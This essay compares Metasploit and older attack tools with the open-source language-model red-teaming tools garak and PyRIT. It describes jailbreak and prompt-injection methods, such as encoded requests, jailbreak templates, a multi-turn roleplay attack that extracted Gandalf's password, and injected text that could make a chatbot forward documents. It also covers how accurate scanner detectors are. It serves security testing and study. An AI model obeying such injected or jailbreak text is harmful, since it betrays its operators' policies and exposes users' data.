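# Metasploit and open attack tools as a precedent for open-source LLM vulnerability probes

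## Scanners, exploit frameworks and probes for language models

Metasploit is a free program for breaking into computers. HD Moore, then a security tester at a small consulting firm, released it in 2003 for other security testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find. Thousands of professionals came to rely on it. Criminals could download it as easily, and critics accused Moore of arming people who could never have written such attacks. Two older programs, the network scanner Nmap and the vulnerability scanner Nessus, are also free tools that help defenders by doing some of what attackers do.

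Since 2023, security researchers have published tools of this sort for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. NVIDIA maintains garak, and Microsoft maintains PyRIT. The makers of these tools often compare them with Nmap and Metasploit. The comparison also serves as a defence of publishing them, on the grounds that the security industry has had this argument before and the older tools proved worth having. How far that record supports publishing tools that attack language models depends on what the older tools did for attackers and defenders, and on whether language models resemble ordinary software in the respects that mattered.

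### Breaking into a file server

A file server might let office staff fetch documents from a shared machine once they type a password. If its programmer reserved enough memory for a password of ordinary length but forgot to check the length, a very long password would overwrite whatever is next to it in memory. An attacker could carefully construct the password so that the machine runs instructions hidden in it.

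The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a weakness in a system that an adversary can use to make it do what its owner forbids. The over-long password, built for this one flaw, is an *exploit*. The hidden instructions are the *payload*, the code that runs on the target once the exploit succeeds, for instance to give the attacker a command line. Moore made the same distinction in an interview, InformationWeek's *Q&A*, saying that the exploit triggers the flaw and delivers the payload, which does everything that follows on the target. The example resembles a real exploit that Moore (2003) listed in *MetaSploit Exploit Framework v1.0*, the message that announced his program. That exploit targeted the password command of War-FTPD, a Windows file server.

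In a *penetration test*, a tester attacks the office's server with the owner's permission to find and report flaws like this one. A *red team* is a group that plays the adversary. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) trace the term to warfare and note that people who work on language models use it more loosely, for almost any attempt to draw undesirable behaviour out of a model by interacting with it.

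Testers use two kinds of program that are easy to confuse. A *scanner* sends test inputs to a system and infers weaknesses from the replies. For example, a scan of the office network might show that the file server runs a software version with a known flaw. An *exploit framework* stores exploits and payloads as interchangeable modules behind one interface, so a tester can pick an exploit for that flaw, attach a payload and take control of the machine.

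### Talking a chatbot out of a password

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to text. Companies that build products on language models add *safeguards*, which include training the model to refuse certain requests, giving it standing instructions that the user does not see, and filtering its input and output. The company Lakera built a game around such safeguards, in which players write to a chatbot, Gandalf, to try to get a password it has been instructed to keep secret. At each of the ten levels, Lakera adds stronger instructions, lists of blocked words or further filters. In *PyRIT*, Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024) had another language model, GPT-4o, play the game automatically, and it extracted the passwords of the first four levels.

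A message that gets the model to reveal the password is a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a language model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. It is also a *prompt injection*, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. When the attacker and the user are different people, an input can be one without being the other. For example, an attacker can hide text in a web page that someone else later asks an assistant to summarize. If the assistant follows the hidden text, the attack is a prompt injection, but it is a jailbreak only if the text asks for something the safeguards are meant to refuse.

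Differences between Gandalf and the file server complicate the comparison. Gandalf has no equivalent of the missing length check, a specific line that a programmer left out and could add. Whether Gandalf has a vulnerability at all depends on what Lakera wanted from it. Without the instruction to keep the password secret, the same model would give it to anyone who asked, and nobody would call that a breach. Derczynski and colleagues call the notion of an AI vulnerability "nebulous" for this reason, and argue that a model with no policy behind it has no failure mode. Results also depend more on chance. When Microsoft announced PyRIT, it observed that the same attack on ordinary software tends to give similar results each time, whereas the same prompt can produce different replies from the same AI system. A tester therefore learns rather little from one failed attempt with a prompt.

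### Five tools

Gordon Lyon, also known as Fyodor, published **Nmap** in the magazine *Phrack* on 1 September 1997. Machines on a network offer services such as web pages or mail at numbered *ports*, and a port scanner like Nmap tries the numbers to see which ones respond. Lyon recalls in the preface to his Nmap manual that he wrote the program for his own use, to merge various special-purpose scanners into one free tool of barely 2,000 lines. According to the Nmap project's timeline, the first release had no version number because he planned no others, but popular demand led him to release an improved version four days later. Nmap can now also identify operating systems and software versions, and many administrators use it simply to keep an inventory of their machines.

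**Nessus (1998).** According to Tenable's *Nessus turns 15*, Renaud Deraison was 17 when he released Nessus, a scanner that tested machines for known weaknesses. In *Announce : Nessus Alpha 1*, Deraison (1998) offered it to everyone, "not only those who can afford it or experts who can understand it". The first version had 46 plugins, each a separate test, and Deraison had Lyon's permission to use Nmap inside it. He also warned people to run it only against their own networks. Price was a large part of the reason for the project. In its statement of aims, which Webster (1999) reproduced in *Nessus 990201 released*, the developers complained that universities and other bodies neglected security because they feared the cost. By 2000 Nessus performed more than 500 checks. In *Nessus* (2000), a USENIX magazine article for system administrators, Deraison and Jordan Hrycaj explained that it ran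 real attacks to learn whether a weakness was present but stopped short of a break-in.

**Metasploit (2003).** Moore (2010) writes in *Metasploit and Money* that the project grew out of frustration with the exploits that penetration testers found on the internet. Many contained obsolete payloads or memory addresses that fitted only one version of the target, and few came with notes that would let a tester adapt them. His managers had no time to spare for a better solution, so he built one for fun, at first as a game in which the target network was the map and the exploits were the weapons. Version 1.0 had 11 exploits by his later count, though his announcement lists only eight. Version 2.0, released six months later, had 19 exploits and 27 payloads. Moore told InformationWeek that the developers originally wanted only expert users. By the time of that interview, the collection had grown to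 156 exploits and 76 payloads, and the developers were giving in to demand for a graphical interface.

**garak (2023).** Leon Derczynski, of NVIDIA and the IT University of Copenhagen, started garak (Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit), and the code later moved to NVIDIA's GitHub account. The tool has *probes*, which each send adversarial prompts to a language model to bring out one kind of failure, and *detectors*, which decide whether a reply counts as a failure. The failures range from prompt injection and leaks of training data to false claims and slurs, a much wider range than Nessus looked for. Like Deraison, Derczynski and colleagues wanted non-experts to be able to use their tool. They wrote it for penetration testers and for security staff with little AI experience.

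**PyRIT (2024).** The Python Risk Identification Toolkit began in 2022 as a set of one-off scripts inside Microsoft's AI red team, and the company published it in February 2024 for security professionals and machine-learning engineers. PyRIT can send a prompt, score the reply and use that score to compose its next prompt, repeating until it reaches the tester's goal. In its announcement, Microsoft says it used the tool in one exercise on a Copilot AI assistant to generate several thousand malicious prompts and evaluate the answers in hours instead of weeks. The company also says that automation does not replace manual testing. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report that the red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations by October 2024.

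### "Nmap for LLMs"

garak's developers put the comparison with older tools at the top of their project page. In December 2024 NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* carried the sentence "If you know nmap, it's nmap for LLMs". By June 2026 NVIDIA had replaced it with a broader and vaguer one, in which garak does "somewhat similar things" to both Nmap and Metasploit.

In their research paper on garak, Derczynski and colleagues compare the tools more precisely. They write that garak mimics the mechanics of Nmap, since Nmap sends packets to a network and analyses the responses, while garak does the same with prompts to a model. They first mention Metasploit as something the AI field lacked. Organisations such as OWASP, which publishes lists of common software risks, had begun to catalogue the weaknesses of language models, but they write that no framework existed for exploiting those weaknesses,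 as Metasploit did for conventional software. (PyRIT had been public for about four months by then, with a stock of known jailbreaks, though Microsoft did not organise it around such a catalogue.) They also liken adding a probe to garak to contributing an exploit to Metasploit, and advise readers to treat the two tools with the same care, using garak only with proper authorisation.

In 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a tool for attacking the machine-learning systems of the time. It gave Counterfit workflows and terminology similar to Metasploit's because security professionals already knew them. Counterfit turned out not to suit generative AI, so Microsoft built PyRIT. PyRIT's link to Metasploit is indirect, since the announcement of PyRIT cites garak as earlier work and does not mention Metasploit.

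These comparisons all come from toolmakers describing their own products, and a familiar name quickly explains an unfamiliar program to potential users. They are good evidence that the toolmakers see themselves as working in a tradition, but not that the tradition fits.

### Three claims inside "precedent"

Calling Metasploit a precedent for garak or PyRIT may involve up to three claims, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

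Nmap and garak work in largely the same way, in that both send something and read what comes back. Metasploit is less similar to garak. A successful Metasploit exploit runs a payload that gives the tester control of a machine, whereas a successful garak probe produces text that the model should not have written. Derczynski and colleagues say that garak does not deal with code execution or faulty access controls in the surrounding system. PyRIT is closer to an exploit framework because it pursues a goal over many exchanges, but it too usually gets only output from the model. The difference is smaller when a product lets its model operate other software.

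Another is a forecast that **their histories will run alike**. Moore remembers that people first told him to drop Metasploit and then, when it improved, dismissed it as a tool for "script kiddies", a disparaging name for attackers who run other people's tools without understanding them. eWeek's *Open-Source Exploit Tool* reports that a researcher at an early presentation voiced the same worry. But Moore told eWeek that the framework was fast becoming a standard tool, and he was right. NVIDIA now makes a similar claim on *garak*'s home page, that independent articles constantly recommend garak as the industry standard. However, Nmap, Nessus and Metasploit come to mind as precedents because they lasted, so they cannot show how often a published attack tool turns out well. The tools also had different starts, since Metasploit was independent for six years before the security company Rapid7 bought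 it in 2009, while PyRIT came from a company that sells the kind of system it attacks.

The most important claim for policy is that the reasons for publishing exploit frameworks also justify publishing probes for language models. Derczynski and colleagues make nearly this argument for garak. They concede that it may at first help malicious users, but answer that finding weaknesses tends to make systems safer when the finders report them, and that published exploits have spurred research into defences. Microsoft's red team also acknowledges the risk in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), quoting the maxim that a more powerful tool can do more good or more damage and describing that tension as central to PyRIT.

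This third claim does not follow from the other two. Two tools that work in the same way can have opposite effects if defenders can repair one kind of target but not the other. Moore defended Metasploit to eWeek on the grounds that most of its modules reworked exploit code that was already public. If so, its *uplift* was small, meaning what an attacker achieves with a tool beyond what they would have achieved without it. That defence applies well to the known jailbreaks in PyRIT's first release, but less well to the new attacks that both garak and PyRIT can generate, because those have not been published before. The office can also repair its file server by installing a corrected version, whereas Lakera cannot repair Gandalf that way because there is no missing line of code to restore.

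## How Nmap and Metasploit work

To break into the office file server from the earlier example, a tester can use Nmap to find the server and identify the program it runs. A vulnerability scanner then checks that program for known flaws, and Metasploit carries out the break-in. Criminals can use the same programs in the same way.

### Finding the file server and its flaws

Nmap sends packets, which are small units of data, to a range of addresses and records which machines reply. It then tries the ports on each machine that replied. Nmap's *Service and Application Version Detection* includes a sample scan of the project's own web server. In about 15 seconds, Nmap checked 100 ports, found four open and identified the programs using them, including version 2.2.3 of the Apache web server.

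The port number alone is not enough to identify a program, because administrators can run any service on any port. Nmap therefore sends the program test messages and compares the replies with stored patterns. Nmap's *Service and Version Detection* calls these messages probes, a word that garak's developers also chose for their modules. If a reply fully matches a pattern, Nmap identifies the program and stops. According to Nmap's *Technique Described*, a "soft" match identifies only the type of service, and Nmap then sends only probes suited to that type.

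Some programs are harder to recognise. Version 2 of Skype replied to a web request with an ordinary web server's error message, but sent random-looking data in reply to anything else. The Nmap developers suspected that Skype's makers wanted to hide it from internet providers who saw it as competition. Nmap's *Version Detection Using NSE* describes a short script by Brandon Enright that detects Skype by sending both kinds of message and comparing the replies. Nmap keeps its ordinary patterns for recognising services in a text file that users can extend. It can name a service only if someone has recorded what that service's replies look like.

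Version numbers matter because a given flaw usually affects only certain versions of a program. A vulnerability scanner has a list of known flaws and checks each machine against it. Nessus often did this by running a real attack that stopped short of a break-in, but a scanner can also look for the conditions that a flaw requires. Pentest-Tools.com, which sells an online scanner, describes such a check in its *Changelog* (2026). The flaw affects Apache versions 2.4.55 to 2.4.70, and only if the administrator has turned on the HTTP/2 protocol. The scanner reads the version and tests whether the server accepts HTTP/2, but never sends the request that triggers the flaw. The company warns that on some Linux systems a repaired server can still report an old version, and that a server may hide its version. The check therefore only infers that the flaw is present, and a tester who wants proof has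 to try an exploit.

### What was wrong with public exploits

In 2003 a tester who needed an exploit for the file server might search the internet for a *proof of concept*, a small program written to show that one flaw was real. Moore's team depended on a large collection of public tools and tried three times to organize its exploits. After working on a replacement for six months, Moore had a short list of faults that almost all public exploits shared.

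The over-long password shows why these faults mattered. When the password overflows, it can overwrite the memory address of the next instruction to run. The exploit has to supply a new address that leads to the payload, and the right address often differs between versions of Windows. An exploit with one fixed address might therefore work on its author's machine but only crash the tester's target. Authors also rarely noted how many bytes of payload would fit, or which characters the payload had to avoid because, for example, the server might treat them as the end of the password and discard the rest. The payload was part of the same program, and a tester who wanted to replace an obsolete one had to discover these limits on a copy of the target. Moore concluded that typical exploits of this kind were useless for professional work.

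### Interchangeable parts

Moore's solution was to separate the exploit from the payload and have the exploit's author record the limits in a form the program could use. A Metasploit exploit module contains the code that triggers a flaw, the target versions it works on and the restrictions on its payload. A payload module contains only the code that runs afterwards. An *encoder* module rewrites a payload to remove the characters that the exploit rules out, according to the FreeBSD operating system project's description of Metasploit's encoder library.

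To attack the file server, a tester searches the module library for the name of the server software or the flaw's public catalogue number. Each entry shows details such as the disclosure date and a rank based on the possible impact on the target, according to Rapid7's *The Modules Page*. The tester picks an exploit and enters the server's address and a few other options. Metasploit selects a default payload, which the tester can replace with any other compatible one before running the exploit. Choosing a good default takes some knowledge of likely targets. Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap-Up 12/19/2025* (2025) reports that the developers changed one exploit's default payload because the old one needed a download program that many targets might not have.

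Many payloads arrive in two stages because exploits often leave very little space for them (Rapid7, 2015). A tiny program opens a connection to the tester's machine and uses it to download a larger one. According to Metasploit's *How Payloads Work*, this also lets the developers reuse the larger program with several kinds of connection. Space is still scarce, and Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released* (2026) describes a new option that cut one initial command from 2,374 characters to 38 by leaving the rest for a later download.

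Metasploit 2.0 shows how much work the modular design saved. It had 19 exploits and 27 payloads, or 46 modules in all. If every payload worked with every exploit, a tester could assemble 19 × 27 = 513 attacks, each of which would have needed its own program under the old arrangement. Each new payload could add as many as 19 attacks, and each new exploit as many as 27, without changes to the other modules.

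The real number of pairings was lower, because a Windows payload does not run on Linux. Suppose, as an invented example, that 12 of the 19 exploits and 17 of the 27 payloads were for Windows and the rest were for Linux. That would leave 12 × 17 + 7 × 10 = 274 pairings. Size reduces the number further, since some exploits cannot carry the larger payloads, according to *Payload Types* by the training company OffSec. The developer of an exploit module decides which payloads it accepts. According to malicious.link's *Metasploit Payloads Explained Part 1* (2011), a module may accept any Windows payload or only one particular payload.

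Metasploit lists the payloads available with each exploit, so a script can go through the pairings automatically. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) did this in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* to learn what Metasploit attacks look like in network traffic. Their script retrieved version 2.7's exploits and their payloads, then ran every pairing against decoy machines with the default options, without anyone having to adapt an exploit by hand.

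### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

Metasploit was free, but commercial programs of its kind came before it. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier quote a survey by Lyon, Nmap's author, who wrote that Core Impact and Canvas already offered similar abilities to people who could afford them.

Moore wrote version 1.0 in Perl because he knew that language best. It came out in October 2003 with a text menu. Someone known as spoonm sent him a particularly harsh email about the code, then became the project's second developer. For version 2.0, released in April 2004, they rewrote the whole program and gave it a new module format. Experienced exploit writers dismissed it as a wrapper around other people's work, although Moore says he and spoonm had rewritten all 19 exploits from scratch. Matt Miller, known as skape, joined soon afterwards and improved the payloads and encoders, as spoonm had improved the overall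 design.

Outside contributions followed, but many were not ready to use. Moore admits that the core developers completely rewrote the first two or three modules from most new contributors, but still credited them. He saw this as a way to keep quality consistent and encourage people to send more.

Perl became a problem as the program grew. Metasploit's payloads are exact sequences of bytes, and they broke when Perl 5.8.0 began to treat all text as Unicode, a standard for encoding the world's writing systems. Perl also worked poorly on Windows. The developers chose Ruby over several other languages because its way of organising code into objects suited exploits and payloads. They also changed the design, so they could not simply translate the roughly 40,000 lines of existing code. Version 3.0 took 18 months and came out in early 2007, under a more restrictive licence.

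### What counts as an exploit framework

An exploit framework stores exploits and payloads as separate modules, records which payloads each exploit can carry, and combines a compatible pair at the user's request. A scanner is not an exploit framework, because it looks for flaws without taking control of the machine. A proof of concept is not one either, because it usually has one exploit and a fixed payload. Remote-control tools are also excluded, because they send commands to a machine after a break-in and need no exploit if the attacker got in with a stolen password.

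Metasploit includes more than this definition requires. One of its payloads, Meterpreter, is a remote-control tool. Metasploit's module index lists 6,168 modules, including 2,629 exploits, 1,706 payloads, 49 encoders, 652 scanners and 431 modules for use after a break-in. The library is still growing, and most of the people who add to it are volunteers. Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* (2026) reports 139 new modules and 66 contributors for the year, 41 of whom had not contributed code before. Rapid7's August *Metasploit Wrap Up* (2026) announced thirteen new modules in a single update.

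Metasploit's count of exploits is only a rough guide to how many vulnerabilities it can attack because, according to Rapid7, the project calls a module an exploit if it delivers a payload. In 2025 a volunteer moved dozens of modules into the exploit category, although their purpose is to keep access to a machine the tester has already entered. However, a module that uses two flaws in the management program N-able N-central to read files counts as auxiliary.

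Some of Metasploit's newer targets are products built on language models. Rapid7's *Metasploit Pro Version 5.1.0-2026073001 Release Notes* (2026) list an exploit for Flowise, a program for building AI applications. One feature of Flowise has a language model write Python code and then runs that code without isolating it properly, so a prompt injection can make the server run an attacker's code. The attack fits Metasploit's design because it ends with a payload on a machine. Flowise's developers can fix the flaw by isolating the code, even if the model remains just as easy to manipulate.

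### The skill that Metasploit replaces

Metasploit removes most of the programming from an attack. The module's author has already written the exploit, adapted it to different versions of the target and recorded its limits, and the framework fits the payload to those limits. A user who could do none of this can still run the exploit, which is why critics called Metasploit a tool for script kiddies.

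Moore's own account of public exploits weakens his defence to eWeek that most modules reworked code that was already public. If that code was useless to professionals until someone repaired it, a repaired version could help an unskilled attacker considerably, even when it revealed no new flaw. How much such repairs help attackers overall depends on how many had targets in reach and lacked only a working exploit.

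The user still has to choose a target, find a way to reach it over the network and select an exploit that suits it. Defenders may notice the attack. Control of one office file server is of little use to someone who does not know what to look for on it or how to reach other machines from there. In Help Net Security's *Past, present and future of Metasploit*, an interview from about a year after Rapid7 bought the project, Moore called the free program "a bag of tools" and contrasted it with a paid edition that led users through scanning, exploiting and reporting.

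The free program helps with some of these tasks too. Meterpreter can download files, collect scrambled copies of passwords and reach into other networks. Rapid7 seems to overstate how hard Meterpreter is to detect. Its glossary claims that most intrusion detection systems cannot detect Meterpreter because it runs in memory. Yet the company says it recently removed fixed strings from Meterpreter's core to make it harder to detect, and version 6.5 added a way to disguise its web traffic. The developers would have had little reason to make these changes if security products could not recognise it.

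Version 6.5, from July 2026, also lets AI applications operate Metasploit. Rapid7 describes 16 functions for this, 12 of which only search the library or read information that the tester has collected. The other four, which are off by default, can take actions such as running modules and sending commands to a compromised machine. Rapid7 explains that with these four on, a language model could identify likely targets, find a matching exploit, run it and interpret the results. Metasploit used to leave these tasks to its user. The default setting protects a tester from an AI assistant that acts without approval, but an attacker can change it.

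## How garak and PyRIT test a language model

Suppose the office with the file server also sets up a chatbot that answers employees' questions about its documents. A tester can use Nmap and Metasploit to check the machine it runs on, but neither tool shows whether a user can persuade the chatbot to do something the office forbids. To find out, the tester has to send the chatbot messages and judge its replies. garak does this mainly with a large collection of known attacks, while PyRIT mainly has a second language model write the attacks.

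### A garak run

The tester starts garak from the command line and names the target. A *generator* then connects to it. According to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, the generator handles logging in, waiting and similar chores, so the rest of the program can treat the target as something that takes a prompt and returns text. garak has generators for models on the tester's own machine, for the services of OpenAI, Amazon and others, and for almost any web service that returns text. The tester can therefore test either the bare model or the office's finished chatbot. A test of the bare model leaves out the office's own instructions and filters.

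By default garak runs every probe it has, but the tester can choose one family. The encoding probes, for example, test whether the model will decode and comply with a request disguised in a code such as Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits. Each probe specifies which prompts to send and how often. Because replies vary, garak requests several for each prompt. The default is ten, according to NVIDIA, so 84 prompts produce 840 replies.

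A *buff* can alter the prompts before they reach the target, for instance by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back. Derczynski and colleagues compare this with fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program many slightly altered inputs to see which break it.

garak stores each prompt and its replies in a record called an *attempt*, which a detector then examines. The simplest detectors look for fixed strings. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character without rules and to announce that it has done so, and the detector looks for the announcement. Other detectors are trained classifiers, for example for toxic language. One detector looks facts up. It works with a probe that asks for computer code, and it checks whether the software packages in the model's answer exist in PyPI, the public index of Python packages. An invented package counts as a failure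 because an attacker could register the name and publish malicious code under it.

The *harness* pairs probes with detectors and runs the scan. garak's *Managing it* describes two harnesses. The default harness runs each probe with its recommended detectors, and the other runs every chosen probe with every chosen detector.

At the end, garak produces a report detailing every attempt, a *hitlog* of only the successful ones, and a web page summarising the scores. It also prints a row on screen for each probe and detector. A row ending in 840/840 means all 840 replies passed.

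A model can pass a probe even when its safeguards did not work. In an example on NVIDIA's project page, ChatGPT failed the encoding probes far more often than an older variant of GPT-3, which failed on only two of the encodings. NVIDIA concludes that the newer model is much more susceptible. The older model probably did better because it could not decode most of the messages.

Most of garak's probes send prepared prompts in order, but one uses a language model trained to attack. Derczynski and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on conversations in which people had drawn toxic replies out of a model, so that it could write the human side. In its conversations with seven models, the share of toxic replies ranged from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. garak can retrain the attacking model on successful attempts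 from earlier scans. In June 2026 NVIDIA still described the probe as a prototype.

### A PyRIT run

PyRIT is a library, so the tester writes a short program that connects its components. Lopez Munoz and colleagues describe six of these components as of October 2024.

In a simple run, a *dataset* supplies a request that the model being tested should refuse and, if the tester wants one, a template, which is a known jailbreak with a gap for the request. A *converter* then changes the form of the message, for example by swapping letters for digits, translating the text, changing its tone or turning it into an image or speech. The *target* component sends the message and collects the reply, and a *scorer* judges the reply. *Memory* stores everything, including the original message, so that a tester can later tell what a scrambled message asked for. The *orchestrator* runs these steps in order.

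A PyRIT target can be a chatbot, but it can also send an email or add text to a web page that an AI system may later read. This lets a tester try a prompt injection in which the attacker never talks to the model directly.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues used PyRIT to attack Gandalf, Lakera's password game, over several turns. They gave GPT-4o a written objective, and it wrote a message to Gandalf. A scorer then checked whether the reply contained a password and gave a reason for its result. If there was no password, GPT-4o could read the conversation so far and try something else. Gandalf processed each message without the earlier ones, while PyRIT stored them all, and the researchers say this made Gandalf susceptible to persistent probing.

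However, the objective given to GPT-4o already contained the attack, which was to play a part in the wizard's story and ask for the password in a disguised spelling. On the first level, this worked with a single message. The experiment is better evidence that PyRIT can repeat and vary a person's attack than that it can find new weaknesses alone.

PyRIT also includes attack methods from published research. In some, one model keeps rewriting a prompt until the target produces the output the attacker wants. Others begin with a harmless question and escalate over several turns. A tester can run any of them by choosing the matching orchestrator and filling in the settings. As with Metasploit, the tester doesn't have to program the attack.

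### Matching the parts to Nmap and Metasploit

| Task | garak | PyRIT (2024) | Closest part of the older tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the target | generator | target | address and port settings in both |
| Attack it | probe | dataset and orchestrator | Metasploit exploit; Nmap's test messages |
| Change the form of the attack | buff | converter | Metasploit encoder |
| Interpret the reply | detector | scorer | Nmap's stored patterns |
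| Combine the parts | harness | orchestrator | Metasploit's pairing of exploits and payloads |
| Keep a record | report and hitlog | memory | Nmap's scan results |
| Run code on the target after success | none | none | Metasploit payload |

The request that PyRIT puts into a template is the nearest thing to a Metasploit payload. The template gets past the safeguards, as an exploit would, and the request determines what the attacker gets. As in Metasploit, keeping the two separate lets a tester combine them, so 20 templates and 50 requests produce 1,000 prompts without the tester writing each one. But a Metasploit exploit comes with a record of the payloads it can carry. Nobody can work out such limits for a jailbreak template in advance, so the tester has to try the combinations.

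Metasploit's encoders change how a payload is written but not what it does when it runs. PyRIT's converters and garak's buffs can make an attack ineffective, because a paraphrase can change what a request means and a model may fail to decode a scrambled one. If the attack fails, the tester does not know whether the safeguards stopped it or the change to the prompt broke it.

Variation between replies causes more trouble. Nmap can stop at the first full match, whereas a chatbot may refuse a request four times and comply the fifth time. The developers of garak point out in garak's *Reporting* that an average success rate makes such a jailbreak look mild, at 20%, although an attacker who can retry needs it to work only once. garak therefore also reports *hit@k*, an estimate of how often at least one of *k* tries succeeds. It borrows the formula from research on models that write code. If *c*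 of a prompt's *n* replies were failures of the model, then

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With one failure in five replies, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 40%, and hit@5 is 100%. The last figure only records that the prompt worked once in this run. If each reply really had a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others, a new set of five would include a failure about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

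Failure is also harder to define. A file server that runs a stranger's code has failed almost regardless of what its owner intended, whereas a chatbot's failure depends on its operator's policy, as with Gandalf's password. garak's detectors have assumptions about that policy built in. The toxicity detector, for instance, treats toxic text as a failure, which suits the office chatbot but might not suit a tool that helps moderators write examples of abuse. A PyRIT user can write the operator's policy into the question that the scorer answers, though this takes more work.

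A successful probe leaves the tester with a piece of text. According to garak's documentation, a model that outputs whatever a malicious user wants offers a path to control of the system, "assuming other weaknesses are present". If the office chatbot can only answer questions, the damage is limited to its answer. If it can also send email, the same manipulation might make it forward a confidential document. The severity depends on what the office allows the email tool to do, which the tester can't learn from the reply alone. Because there is no payload, a garak user also has to trust the detector's result, whereas a Metasploit user can confirm that an exploit worked by getting a command line on the server.

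Finally, it is hard to tell which flaw a probe has found. A Metasploit user can look up an exploit by the public catalogue number of its flaw, and the software's maker can cite the same number when it publishes a fix. garak's probes also have stable names, but the names identify attacks rather than flaws. Two jailbreaks might exploit the same weakness in a model, or one jailbreak might exploit several, and nobody has a list of the weaknesses. garak can sort its results into broad categories such as OWASP's, but Derczynski and colleagues show that the choice of categories affects which problems appear most serious. A tester can also send the results to the AI Vulnerability Database, a non-profit public archive, where others can learn about the failure, but there is usually no patch for them to install. Companies also change models already in use, sometimes from one day to the next, so a prompt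 may stop working without anyone announcing a repair.

### How often the detectors are wrong

If testers have to trust detectors, they need to know how often detectors are wrong. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues measured this at Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024). They ran garak, PyRIT and two other open tools, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, against GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R and Mistral Small with about 5,000 prompts, nearly 4,000 of them from garak. Then they labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and compared their labels with the tools' verdicts. They left out replies whose outcome was ambiguous, which made the labels more dependable but probably also made the detectors look better than they would on ordinary replies.

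Brokman and colleagues' best-known number is garak's error rate of up to 37% "in detecting successful attacks", which they say corresponds to a margin of error of 26%. They give no formula for either figure, but the most natural reading is that garak's detectors missed 37% of the attacks that had worked. This is a worst case, since the 26% comes from one group of attacks on one model, Command R, and garak's next-highest margin was 18%. Some of the other margins are puzzling, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. For PyRIT's single-message attacks on Command R, for example, they list a margin of 0.01%, but one mistake among the 120 such attacks they labelled would come to 0.8%.

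The paper's examples are more convincing. One of Giskard's detectors classified a reply as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the model was saying that it would gladly write unethical content. A garak detector looked for a character's name followed by a colon and missed a reply that had the name without the colon. The rest of that reply was harmless, so whether the attack worked depends on whether playing the character counts as a failure. Detectors that use a language model made different mistakes. PyRIT's scorer treated any refusal as a failed attack, even when the reply went on to give the forbidden information. Giskard has a language model write safety requirements for each product. In one case, it required a way for users to report problems, and the detector then marked a good refusal to help with hacking as a failure. On average, Giskard and PyRIT, the tools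 that relied on language models for judging, were more reliable.

Suppose, for example, that garak makes 1,000 attempts on the office chatbot and 200 succeed. The detector misses 37% of the successes (74) and catches the other 126. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 800 failed attempts (40). garak therefore reports 166 successes, or 16.6%. This is close to the true rate of 20%, but the hitlog contains 40 harmless replies and omits 74 harmful ones. Anyone who uses the hitlog to repair the chatbot will not see those 74.

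The totals are close only because the two kinds of error partly cancel at this success rate. With the same detector, a chatbot that never failed would be reported as failing 5% of the time. One that failed 600 times would get 378 + 20 = 398 hits, for a reported rate of 39.8% instead of the true 60%.

A tester who knows both error rates can correct the overall figure. The corrected rate is the reported rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the difference between the detector's catch rate and its false-alarm rate: (0.166 − 0.05) / (0.63 − 0.05) = 0.20. The correction gives the number of successes but doesn't identify the successful replies that the detector missed.

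More recent measurements suggest that the problem remains. In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues, also at Fujitsu, tested version 0.13.2 of garak on three models, including GPT-5-mini. They set the models' randomness to its minimum and collected about 23,000 replies across 25 kinds of attack. Garak's own detectors and the language model Grok 4.1 then judged the same replies. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies for 22 of the 25 kinds, and on more than half for six. They disagreed on 97% of replies to the probe meant to make a model support false claims, and on 1.3% of replies to the one meant to make it complete a slur.

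Two judges that disagree 97% of the time are surely measuring different things, since coin tosses would agree about half the time. The disagreement does not show which judge is wrong, so Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a referee. On the 22 disputed kinds of attack, garak's detectors matched the referee 72% of the time and Grok matched it 89% of the time. Erez also labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. This reasonably supports using GPT-5.2 as the referee, though the labels came from a single annotator who helped design the study. The 72% is not comparable with the 37% from 2024, because it counts missed successes and false alarms together and leaves out the three kinds of attack on which garak's detectors and Grok mostly agreed.

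The remedy seems cheap. Erez and colleagues raised the match from 72% to about 82% by replacing the few worst detectors with Grok, which added 15 cents to a scan that cost less than $15. Replacing every detector added $5.25 and worked slightly less well than replacing 17, because garak's simple rules were better for some attacks. A vote among three language models did no better than Grok alone.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Security* that a second judge helps when its mistakes are independent of the first's. A reply that both flag is then much stronger evidence of a successful attack than a reply that only one flags. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, the second adds almost nothing. Requiring both to agree also discards real successes. In the invented example, if a second, independent detector with the same error rates rechecked all 166 hits, it would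 keep about 79 of the 126 real ones and only 2 of the 40 false ones. The hitlog would then contain almost no false alarms but lack about 121 of the 200 successes.

Noumi and colleagues also warn against recording a reply as a failed attack when the scorer could not evaluate it. They argue that scorers fail most often on the most evasive and severe replies, so the error makes a target look safer where it is weakest. garak now counts such replies separately and leaves them out of its success rate.

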